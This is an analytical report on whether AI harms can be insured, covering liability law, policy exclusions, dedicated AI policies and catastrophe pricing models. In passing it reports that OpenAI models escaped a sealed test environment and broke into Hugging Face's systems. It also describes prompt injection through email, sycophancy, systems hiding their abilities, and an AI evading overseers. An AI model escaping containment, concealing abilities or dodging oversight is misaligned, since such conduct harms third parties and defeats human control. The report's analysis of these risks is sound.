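Cyber insurance prices have so far changed much less than the attacks have. They rose steeply in 2020 and 2021 after a wave of ransomware, then began falling in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, the broker Marsh's index showed prices down another 4% worldwide but flat in the United States (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Marsh also found that underwriters were examining AI-related risks more closely. That quarter ended before the October attacks, but S&P's December forecast gives little sign of a sudden change. S&P expects that US prices might rise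 in the second half of 2027, while European insurers remain under pressure (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*).

Insurers may be slow to react because most policies last a year and claims take months to develop. Competition also discourages them from being the first to raise prices. American insurers' cyber claims rose to 53% of cyber premiums in 2025, which still left room for profit but was the highest share since the earlier ransomware wave, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). The cyber insurer Coalition has warned that AI attacks could raise both claims and premiums. This differs from 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after a single enormous loss. The autumn attacks have produced many separate losses, which insurers can absorb and eventually price.

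### The argument over a federal cyber backstop

The American terrorism program already covers some cyberattacks, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies them as terrorism. A gang that wants money is not trying to coerce the government, and a faulty software update involves no attacker, so neither would qualify however large the loss. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) told Treasury that because attackers are hard to identify, it would be very uncertain whether the program applied. The program also excludes at least 11% of American cyber insurance, because insurers sell that share as professional liability cover.

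The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute, wants Congress to create a separate reinsurance program for cyber risk because, it argues, private reinsurers cannot solve the accumulation problem on their own. AEGIS, a mutual that insures energy companies, also supports a separate backstop. The broker Aon told Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or limit the largest cyber risks, such as widespread infrastructure failures and attacks by states.

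Opponents think this is premature. The NAIC (2026), which represents state insurance regulators, sees nothing like the shortage of cover that followed September 11. The trade association APCIA says private insurers are still developing solutions. A generous public scheme could interrupt that work. In American aviation, cheap federal cover seems to have kept private insurers out for a decade.

Falling prices support the opponents' case on ordinary cyber cover. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because insurers can offer cheap cover partly by excluding the worst events. The case for a backstop is therefore strongest for losses that private policies don't cover. Yet the Foundation's proposal concentrates on risks that insurers already cover, so it might protect insurers from a huge criminal attack while leaving their customers uninsured against an attack by a hostile state. Extending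 the proposal to state attacks would close that gap, but it would also commit the public to paying for whatever damage another government chooses to inflict.

Congress has not created such a program. In 2022 GAO recommended that Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security assess cyber coverage, and it later told Congress that its recommendations were still open. In its June 2026 report, Treasury set out both sides and promised further study. The bill that extends the terrorism program to 2034 does not change how the program treats cyberattacks. An earlier House version would have required Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of an attack and decide on certification within another 90, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Under those deadlines, the Treasury Secretary would have had to decide on NotPetya almost four months before the American government publicly blamed Russia.

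## What insurance covers for AI harms today

At the end of 2026, most business insurance policies still cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. Some insurers have begun to exclude these losses, and a few sell dedicated AI policies with small limits. Much of this coverage is liability insurance, so its value depends on who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm.

### Who is liable

Suppose an engineering firm uses a chatbot to check a design, the chatbot misses an error, and a balcony collapses. The injured people could sue the firm for negligence, arguing that a careful engineer would have checked the chatbot's answer. They could also sue the chatbot's developer for negligence or under product liability law, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company took reasonable care. Courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product.

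Contracts then shift the loss between the companies. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS. If the firm pays $60,000 a year for the chatbot and owes $2 million for the balcony, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The injured people never agreed to that limit, so they can still sue OpenAI for the full amount. Large developers promise to protect business customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation.

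Early rulings have mostly gone against the businesses that use AI rather than its developers, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*. Air Canada, for example, had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars because of its chatbot. Technology companies face much larger claims. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI over the chatbot's design.

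A person who deliberately uses a model to cause harm is liable too, but liability insurance rarely covers intentional harm, and few people could pay for a catastrophe. Victims would therefore have good reason to sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse.

Sometimes the victim has no relationship with the developer. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to determine who should pay. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its account.

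### New liability rules in Europe and America

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a product was defective if a defect seems likely but the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or a company's lost profits.

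The EU's old Product Liability Directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The revised directive removes that option. This matters to insurers because a single faulty AI model could injure many people.

The change may have less effect than its text suggests. CSIS cites the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who argues that the reform keeps the limitations that made the original directive largely ineffective. Victims brought few claims under that directive and mostly relied on national law. In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

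American courts mostly apply state negligence and product liability law to AI harms. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change this in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. Neither bill sets a dollar limit on liability like the one for nuclear accidents.

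Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Such checks could affect lawsuits even if Congress did not change liability law, because a claimant could use a skipped or failed check as evidence of negligence and a developer could cite a passed one in its defence.

### Silent AI cover

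Whether a silent policy covers an AI loss depends on wording that insurers wrote for other risks. The table gives some examples.

| Type of policy | AI loss it might cover | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | A defective part that an AI inspection system approved injures someone | Whether the policy has an AI exclusion |
| Professional liability | A lawyer relies on court cases that a chatbot invented | Whether the cover extends to mistakes by AI |
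| Cyber | Hidden instructions in an email trick an AI agent into leaking data | Whether this counts as unauthorised access to a computer |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about a company's AI | Whether the directors knew the claims were false |

Coverage under some cyber policies depends on the meaning of "user". If it means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage caused by the company's own AI agent.

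CSIS cites an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it. AIUC sells dedicated AI policies, so it benefits if businesses doubt their existing ones. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re reached a similar conclusion about general liability insurers, which it says don't currently model or price AI risk.

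Silent AI cover can also hide accumulation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that approves a factory's entire run of defective products. A human inspector might have missed one bad unit, but the AI system could cause thousands of identical claims.

### The exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also drafted the 2001 terrorism exclusion, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, including "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code.

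Under that definition, a vision system that only labels parts as good or bad may not be generative AI, so the exclusion might not apply to Lyons's factory. It could still apply if a chatbot had written the inspection software, because the damage would arguably arise out of the chatbot's code.

Some insurers want broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's wording removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. American liability insurers usually have to pay for a policyholder's defence if the lawsuit describes something the policy covers, even if the allegations turn out to be false. Because Berkley's wording also excludes alleged use, a false allegation of AI use could leave the policyholder to pay its own lawyers.

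More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. But an approved exclusion affects customers only when an insurer adds it to their policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own exclusion. One reason to hold back is that insurers that exclude AI may lose customers to those that don't. Insurance Insider finds that falling prices have made insurers more reluctant to exclude AI.

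The Geneva Association, adapting work by the broker Aon, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. It marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. These figures make the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. For example, a business whose general liability policy covers injuries doesn't need its cyber policy to cover them too.

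### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) makes a more detailed comparison. It checks each of 55 threats, mostly from published lists of AI security risks, against 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or extensions, six existing types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public sources, using language models to help find evidence.

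They found no relevant public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 243 as expressly covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. They then sorted the threats into four groups:

- Threats that several insurers say they cover, including invented answers, copyright infringement and the gradual decline of a model's accuracy.
- Threats that mostly depend on silent cover, such as employees using AI tools without permission.
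- Threats that some insurers exclude, even though others may sell cover for them.
- Threats that don't fit ordinary private insurance.

The fourth group contains three different problems. The first is that some AI agents can access private data, read untrusted material and send messages outside the company, which together make them easy to trick into leaking data. Leung and colleagues think companies using these agents should change the design before relying on insurance. The second is companies lying about their AI, which is an old problem because insurers have never wanted to cover deliberate deception. The third is that many businesses depend on one model, and this is the only problem of the three that Leung and colleagues consider new to insurance. None of the products they studied covers the combined losses that a shared model failure would cause across many insurers' customers.

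The 53% share of express cover among the 461 coded combinations is a poor measure of how much AI risk businesses can insure. More than half of the items were AI products, and the count gives a small specialist policy the same weight as a type of cover that millions of businesses buy. Leung and colleagues rarely had the contracts, so they relied on marketing descriptions, and they acknowledge that they would have found much less cover under a stricter standard. They also coded ISO's exclusion as applying to only three threats, although a court could read it much more broadly.

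The amount of cover also does not match the problems that businesses report. A companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found none caused by a gradual decline in accuracy, although seven products cover that risk. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products cover it. Reporting may explain part of the mismatch, because a company is more likely to notice a $25 million fraud than a model that slowly gets worse.

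### Dedicated AI policies

The dedicated policies cover quite different events.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than an agreed standard | Companies that guarantee an AI system's performance |
| Armilla | Inaccurate or invented answers, poor performance and regulatory violations | Businesses that sell or use AI |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, including data leaks and copyright infringement | Companies with AI agents |
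| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large businesses |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, misuse of others' content and breaches of the EU AI Act | Companies with their own generative models |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Cyber policyholders |

Munich Re's product, sold since 2018, is the easiest to price. A company might guarantee that its software will detect 95% of fraudulent payments and promise to compensate customers if it doesn't. If the rate falls to 90%, Munich Re reimburses the company for the compensation it owes. Both sides can measure the detection rate, and nobody has to prove negligence. The policy wouldn't pay if the software met its target but harmed someone in another way.

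Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. These amounts could cover many ordinary lawsuits, but not the largest. Small limits also don't prevent losses from accumulating across customers. If 200 customers with $50 million policies relied on the same faulty model, their insurers could owe up to $10 billion.

AXA XL's policy extension doesn't cover businesses that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS suggests that companies that control their own models are easier to insure, because insurers can check how they trained and tested those models. Most businesses buy access to someone else's model and can't provide that information.

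### How frontier developers cover themselves

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models. He argues that insurers might be able to pay for one very large mistake, but can't afford one that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 separate losses.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action by authors. This is the largest known payment by an AI developer over its training methods, and five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by keeping a library of more than 7 million pirated books. A trial could have led to damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves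 Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Some authors and publishers left the settlement and are still suing.

Accounts differ on who paid for the settlement. CSIS says Anthropic paid from its own balance sheet, while Sellers says insurance "didn't fully pay" for it, which suggests that insurers paid part of it (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The final $450 million became due after Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale in November 2026, according to Entangled Text (*Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

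Anthropic could easily afford the settlement. The company had $131 billion on hand, according to its October prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the settlement was just over 1% of that. A $50 million policy is of little use to a company with that much money.

But developers need their money for other things. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Unlike the principal of a catastrophe bond, a developer's cash is not set aside for claims, so it may be gone when victims need it. A catastrophe could also cut off the developer's income and make it harder to raise new funds.

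OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but until it does, the developer still bears its own losses.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). The company also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026)).

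The warning in Anthropic's prospectus confirms that the company is not counting on insurance to pay for a catastrophe. The warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in a prospectus, since investors can sue over any they leave out.

### A retreat before any catastrophe

Insurers excluded terrorism only after September 11, but they began to exclude AI without any comparable loss. A capital shortage like the one after the attacks therefore can't explain the AI exclusions. This supports the view that insurers avoid risks whose probabilities they don't know.

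Insurers do have some evidence that claims are rising, however. American lawsuits involving generative AI increased by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. Growth from a small base can look dramatic, and Testudo sells insurance against these lawsuits, but such a trend can worry insurers even without a catastrophe.

The terrorism exclusion applied mainly to large attacks, but ISO's generative AI exclusion applies to losses of any size. It removes cover for a single modest injury as well as for thousands of linked claims, even though insurers could probably bear the loss from the single injury.

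Businesses seeking AI cover today are in a better position than those seeking terrorism cover in early 2002, because many can still find a policy without an AI exclusion or buy a dedicated one. CSIS warns that a lack of insurance could, at worst, halt the spread of AI. Similar warnings about construction in 2002 found little support in the building figures, even though mortgage lenders required terrorism cover. AI users face no equally widespread insurance requirement.

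Insurers could withdraw coverage for AI harms faster than they withdrew terrorism coverage, because many already have state approval for their AI exclusions. They had to seek approval for their terrorism exclusions after the September 11 attacks. A large AI loss could persuade most of them to use their AI exclusions at the next renewal.

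## Can losses from a frontier AI catastrophe be priced?

An insurer pricing cover for an AI catastrophe would need to estimate how often one will happen, how much it will cost and how many policyholders it will affect at once, but there are no past claims to work from. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria that insurers have used for four decades to judge whether they can cover a new risk. Nobody can state the largest possible loss or estimate how often losses will happen, and insurers know much less than their customers about how well those customers control the risk.

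Terrorism insurance had similar problems in 2001, but most American businesses can now buy it, with the government sharing the largest losses. Leung and colleagues, who use a shorter list of criteria, suggest asking which obstacle a proposed scheme would remove. A policy limit caps the insurer's losses, and access to a developer's test results can narrow the gap between what the developer and the insurer know. Even with both, the insurer would still not know how often catastrophes will happen.

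### Terrorism and frontier AI compared

| Input to the price | Terrorism | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Few large attacks, but decades of smaller ones and foiled plots | Many small incidents and no catastrophe |
| Severity | Engineers can calculate the damage from a given bomb | Depends on what the system can reach, with no natural ceiling |
| Correlation | Mostly buildings and workers near the target | Users of the same model, anywhere |
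| Adaptation | Attackers change targets and weapons | Attackers adapt, and so might an AI system pursuing its own goals |
| Speed of change | Modellers consulted their experts about twice a year | New models and vulnerabilities appear every few months |
| Legal responsibility | Matters little for property cover | Determines whether a liability insurer pays at all |

A defect in a widely used AI model reaches every customer without extra effort, whereas an attacker needs a second bomb to destroy a second building. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable. It reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, according to Trout and colleagues. Everyone who relied on the model had received the new behaviour at about the same time.

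Insurers of AI must allow for accidents as well as attacks. Intelligence agencies can foil a terrorist plot, but they can do little to stop an AI system from making a mistake while it runs a power grid. The damage also has no obvious upper limit. A truck bomb can destroy only what is near it, whereas many experts warn that AI could help terrorists start a pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion.

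In other respects, AI risk should be easier to price than terrorism. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they could give insurers test results, incident logs and access to staff, whereas no underwriter can inspect a terrorist group. Nuclear insurers, who also have few customers, have varied their premiums by up to about 40% depending on what engineers found at each plant. Trout and colleagues add that these insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite very little data. The insurers' accuracy can be confirmed only for smaller accidents, because there have been too few severe ones.

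Developers can also test a system before they release it, and correct or withdraw it afterwards. They rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw may have less time to do harm than a toxic chemical, whose victims can keep making claims for decades. But developers can't correct, withdraw or replace copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### When the data are out of date

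If the hazard, meaning the expected rate of loss, doubles every *d* months and the insurer's data are *t* months old, the old rate is too low by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI coding agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. If the hazard grew as fast, and an insurer set its rate using losses that were a year old on average, the rate would be too low by a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8. An insurer that had collected $10 million to pay claims would owe $80 million. The table gives the factor for other cases.

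| Time for the hazard to double | Data 6 months old | Data 12 months old | Data 24 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |

However, no one has shown that hazard rises with capability, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the two years.

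An insurer using year-old data would have set a rate per use 2.25 times too high, but a fixed charge for covering all incidents at half of what it needed. This is one reason Trout and colleagues want premiums to follow how much AI a customer uses, not just its revenue. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. A falling rate of mostly small incidents is therefore weak evidence about catastrophes.

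More capable AI models can prevent losses as well as cause them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. With its help, Mozilla issued 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. The effect on insurers depends partly on whether defenders or attackers get such a model first, which a doubling time doesn't measure.

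### The price of a $10 billion layer

Suppose a frontier developer wants a $10 billion layer of cover that pays in full if a catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. The formula that Doherty and colleagues used for terrorism, *P* = *pL* + *cS*, gives the premium as the expected loss plus the yearly cost of the capital backing the cover. Capital for this kind of cover has no established market price, so the table uses assumed rates of 4%, 8% and 12% a year. Premiums are in millions of dollars and exclude expenses.

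| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Expected loss | $10 billion of capital at 4% | $10 billion of capital at 8% | $10 billion of capital at 12% | $2.5 billion of capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 410 | 810 | 1,210 | 210 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 450 | 850 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 1% | 100 | 500 | 900 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 2% | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |

Suppose an insurer holds $10 billion of capital to cover a possible $10 billion loss, and that capital costs 8% a year. If one expert puts the annual chance of the loss at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the premium based on the higher estimate is only 23% higher. The cost of capital affects the premium much more. At a 1% chance of loss, raising the cost of capital from 4% to 12% increases the premium from $500 million to $1.3 billion.

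An insurer might need only $2.5 billion of capital if it covered many unrelated risks that were unlikely to cause losses in the same year. It could then charge far less, but the premium would depend more on the estimated odds, nearly doubling from the lowest estimate to the highest. An AI catastrophe could also lead to claims on the insurer's ordinary policies and reduce the value of its investments. Trout and colleagues note that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. Investors would probably demand a higher return for backing insurance that pays out when their other holdings are losing money, so the higher capital costs in the table may be more realistic.

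Outdated data matter less here than in ordinary insurance. If the insurer assumed a 0.25% chance when the true chance was 2%, an eightfold error, it would charge $825 million instead of $1 billion.

A developer who believed the chance of a catastrophe was 0.1% might still refuse to buy, because it would have to pay $810 million for cover with an expected value of $10 million. The premium would also be a poor guide to the danger. A regulator who saw only a $900 million premium couldn't tell whether the insurer had assumed a 0.1% chance and an 8.9% cost of capital, or a 2% chance and a 7% cost of capital.

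### Test results in place of claims

Trout and colleagues propose pricing AI cover partly from tests of the system. Their formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts for accumulation, the customer's industry, and the system's design and safeguards, and divides by one minus the profit margin. Performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks, supply the probability. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, indicates how bad a failure could be.

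Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles a million requests a year. In tests it makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 requests, and the average mistake costs $200, so the expected annual loss is $20,000. Multiplying that by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.25 for accumulation gives $30,000. With a profit margin of 20% of the premium, the premium is $37,500.

Estimating failure rates from tests can work for frequent, cheap failures, but is much harder for rare ones. If a system completes *n* independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean tests are consistent with about 300 failures in a million uses. To show at the same confidence level that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion clean runs in conditions that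 matched real use.

Most existing safety tests were also not designed to produce probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). They found that 81% tested only for predefined problems, and 79% relied mainly on the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

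Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests involving self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Such requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of real queries. By this formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's own table gives about once in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

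These rates measure how often ordinary users get unwanted answers, not how often insured losses occur. Attackers keep trying, and if a safeguard stopped 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests also can't fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals its abilities.

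Another source of pricing data is an AI agent's trace, the log of the actions it takes for a customer. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score each action on features such as how many systems it could affect, and give no risk score to fully reversible actions. They combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate a loss. The premium is the expected loss plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same amount produced an average pricing error of $17,700, and this method reduced it to $569.

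The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers' own rules generated the losses that the prices had to match. On 5,000 records of coding agents at work, the score was only modestly better than chance at picking out dangerous runs. Given one dangerous run and one safe one, it would rank the dangerous run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues also conclude that insurers can price an agent only in a defined role with limited permissions, because otherwise its past runs aren't comparable. But frontier developers mainly sell general-purpose models, which people use in many roles.

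Insurers could use cruder prices. In response to critics who doubt that insurers can price the risk of individual AI companies, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that simple proxies, such as a company's scale and the sector that uses its products, can keep claims in line with premiums, even if they do little to reward careful companies. That is plausible for ordinary losses, because an insurer learns from them within a few years whether it is charging enough. With catastrophe cover, an insurer could see low claims for many years whether its price was adequate or far too low.

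### Models of shared AI suppliers

Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk of a shared failure, and Xu and colleagues give a formula for what remains. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a common fault affects every policy. As the number of policies grows, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy approaches

√(*q*(1 − *q*)) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)

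If *q* is 1%, and the average loss per policy is $1 million with the fault and $1,000 without it, the standard deviation of that average is about $99,400. It is almost the same for ten thousand policies as for ten million.

Insurers use accumulation models to try to identify which policies a shared fault would affect. Cyber modellers already map which companies depend on each cloud provider. For AI, Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which model providers, cloud services, data sources and tools their customers' AI agents rely on, and which agents deal with each other. They say nobody tracks this systematically today.

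A map would be most useful for outages, because most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Suppose 1,000 policyholders with $5 million limits depend on one model, and 700 of them can switch automatically to another. An outage would cost the insurer at most $1.5 billion. But if the model kept running and gave subtly wrong answers, nobody would know to switch, and the insurer could owe up to $5 billion.

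Insurers can exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. But Trout and colleagues warn that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss was caused by the model or by how the customer set it up. The exclusion would then lead to a dispute over the claim, much as the war exclusions in Merck's property policies did after NotPetya.

Interactions between agents are even harder to model. Agents from different companies could set off a chain reaction, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes, even if no single supplier failed. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time, and they think it is too early to speculate about how frequent or severe the failures would be. Insurers also couldn't use a map of software to foresee a court ruling that widened AI companies' liability.

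### Models of deliberate misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) focuses on cyberattacks, for which there is more data than for other kinds of misuse. For each attack scenario, it estimates the risk without AI and then how AI changes factors such as the number of attacks and their chance of success. Scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, indicate what current models can do, and human experts and language models make estimates based on such scores. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these estimates, and repeated sampling from it produces a range of results.

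A simplified example shows how the factors multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on a certain kind of company, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Annual losses would be $100 million. If AI increased both the number of attacks and the success rate by half, losses would rise to $225 million.

Errors multiply too, so if the estimates of three factors were each double the true value, the total would be eight times too high. Insurers could at least compare a cybercrime forecast with the next year's claims, but they have almost no baseline for biological attacks, and evidence about AI's contribution soon goes out of date. *Dark Speculation* cites a 2024 RAND exercise in which a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. An insurer couldn't safely assume that this finding holds for newer models.

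To calculate its expected loss, a developer's insurer would have to predict court rulings as well as misuse. If criminals used AI to cause $1 billion of damage, a court might hold the developer liable for all of it, some of it or none.

### A Treasury-style data call for AI

In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues propose an annual data call for AI catastrophes, modelled on Treasury's terrorism data call, in which insurers estimate the losses from a hypothetical attack. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond to the terrorism data call, and the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Trout and colleagues suggest that Treasury start more simply, by using an AI-enabled attack as one year's terrorism scenario.

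An AI catastrophe might spread around the world and trigger others, so a scenario as specific as a car bomb in one city could miss most of the damage. Carpenter and colleagues accept this concern but argue that the harm from a bioweapon or a huge cyberattack would resemble losses that insurers already have to consider. They add that nobody can know whether such scenario modelling is feasible without trying it.

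They expect underwriters to restrain exaggerated fears by playing down the least plausible catastrophes. But Treasury asks insurers how large a loss would be, not how likely it is, so a copy of its data call wouldn't restrain those fears. Treasury has also nearly always left out liability claims, which could be most of what a developer's insurers would pay.

*Dark Speculation*, which has the same lead author, describes a version that does require probabilities. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. One group writes a detailed scenario, perhaps using war games. Underwriters, working separately, then estimate how often the event would happen, λ, and its average cost, ξ, which gives an expected yearly loss of λξ. The agency in charge publishes the scenario and the estimates, then repeats the process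 with a new scenario.

An analyst who doesn't take part might still notice a given danger, with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate differs from the one that the exercise produces by

(π − 1)λξ

Suppose underwriters think a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion. The expected annual loss is then $500 million. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing the danger would, on average, count only $150 million of that.

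The formula shows that the analyst underestimates the risk only if the underwriters are right. The model allows for random errors in their loss estimates but assumes they average out to zero. If the true yearly chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $50 million, and the analyst's $150 million would be closer than the underwriters' $500 million. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens. It also considers what would happen if the underwriters were too anxious, and it separates them from the scenario writers so that they can be sceptical of a dramatic story.

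The model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack could make others more likely, and damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. Criminals might learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with goals of its own might use them to avoid the actions that its overseers were prepared to detect. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for insurers to share what they learn.

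### Which losses insurers can bound

The table shows what could limit an insurer's loss in six cases, and what it would still not know.

| Loss | What bounds the insurer's loss | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A system performs below a guaranteed standard | Repeated tests and the payment fixed in the contract | Little, while the system and its use stay the same |
| A model provider has an outage | The number of customers without a backup, and their policy limits | How often long outages happen |
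| A widely used model has a hidden defect | The number of users and their policy limits | How often this happens, and how long the defect goes unnoticed |
| Criminals use AI in a very large cyberattack | Policy limits | How quickly attackers and defenders adapt |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Policy limits | Frequency, total damage and who is liable |
| Humans lose control of an AI system | Policy limits | Frequency, total damage and whether insurers could still pay |

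Limits work only if the contract makes clear how many times they apply. Thousands of customers might suffer from similar errors over several months, and a court would have to decide whether these were one loss or many, as juries did for the World Trade Center. Trout and colleagues suggest stating in the policy what makes errors count as a single loss, such as coming from the same bad dataset. An insurer can also cap the total it will pay under the policy in a year.

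With such terms, an insurer can calculate its worst loss from a $10 billion layer without knowing anything about how AI might fail. Victims have much less certainty about compensation, because if a developer's model contributed to $1 trillion of damage, the layer would cover 1% of it.

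## Does liability insurance make AI developers more careful?

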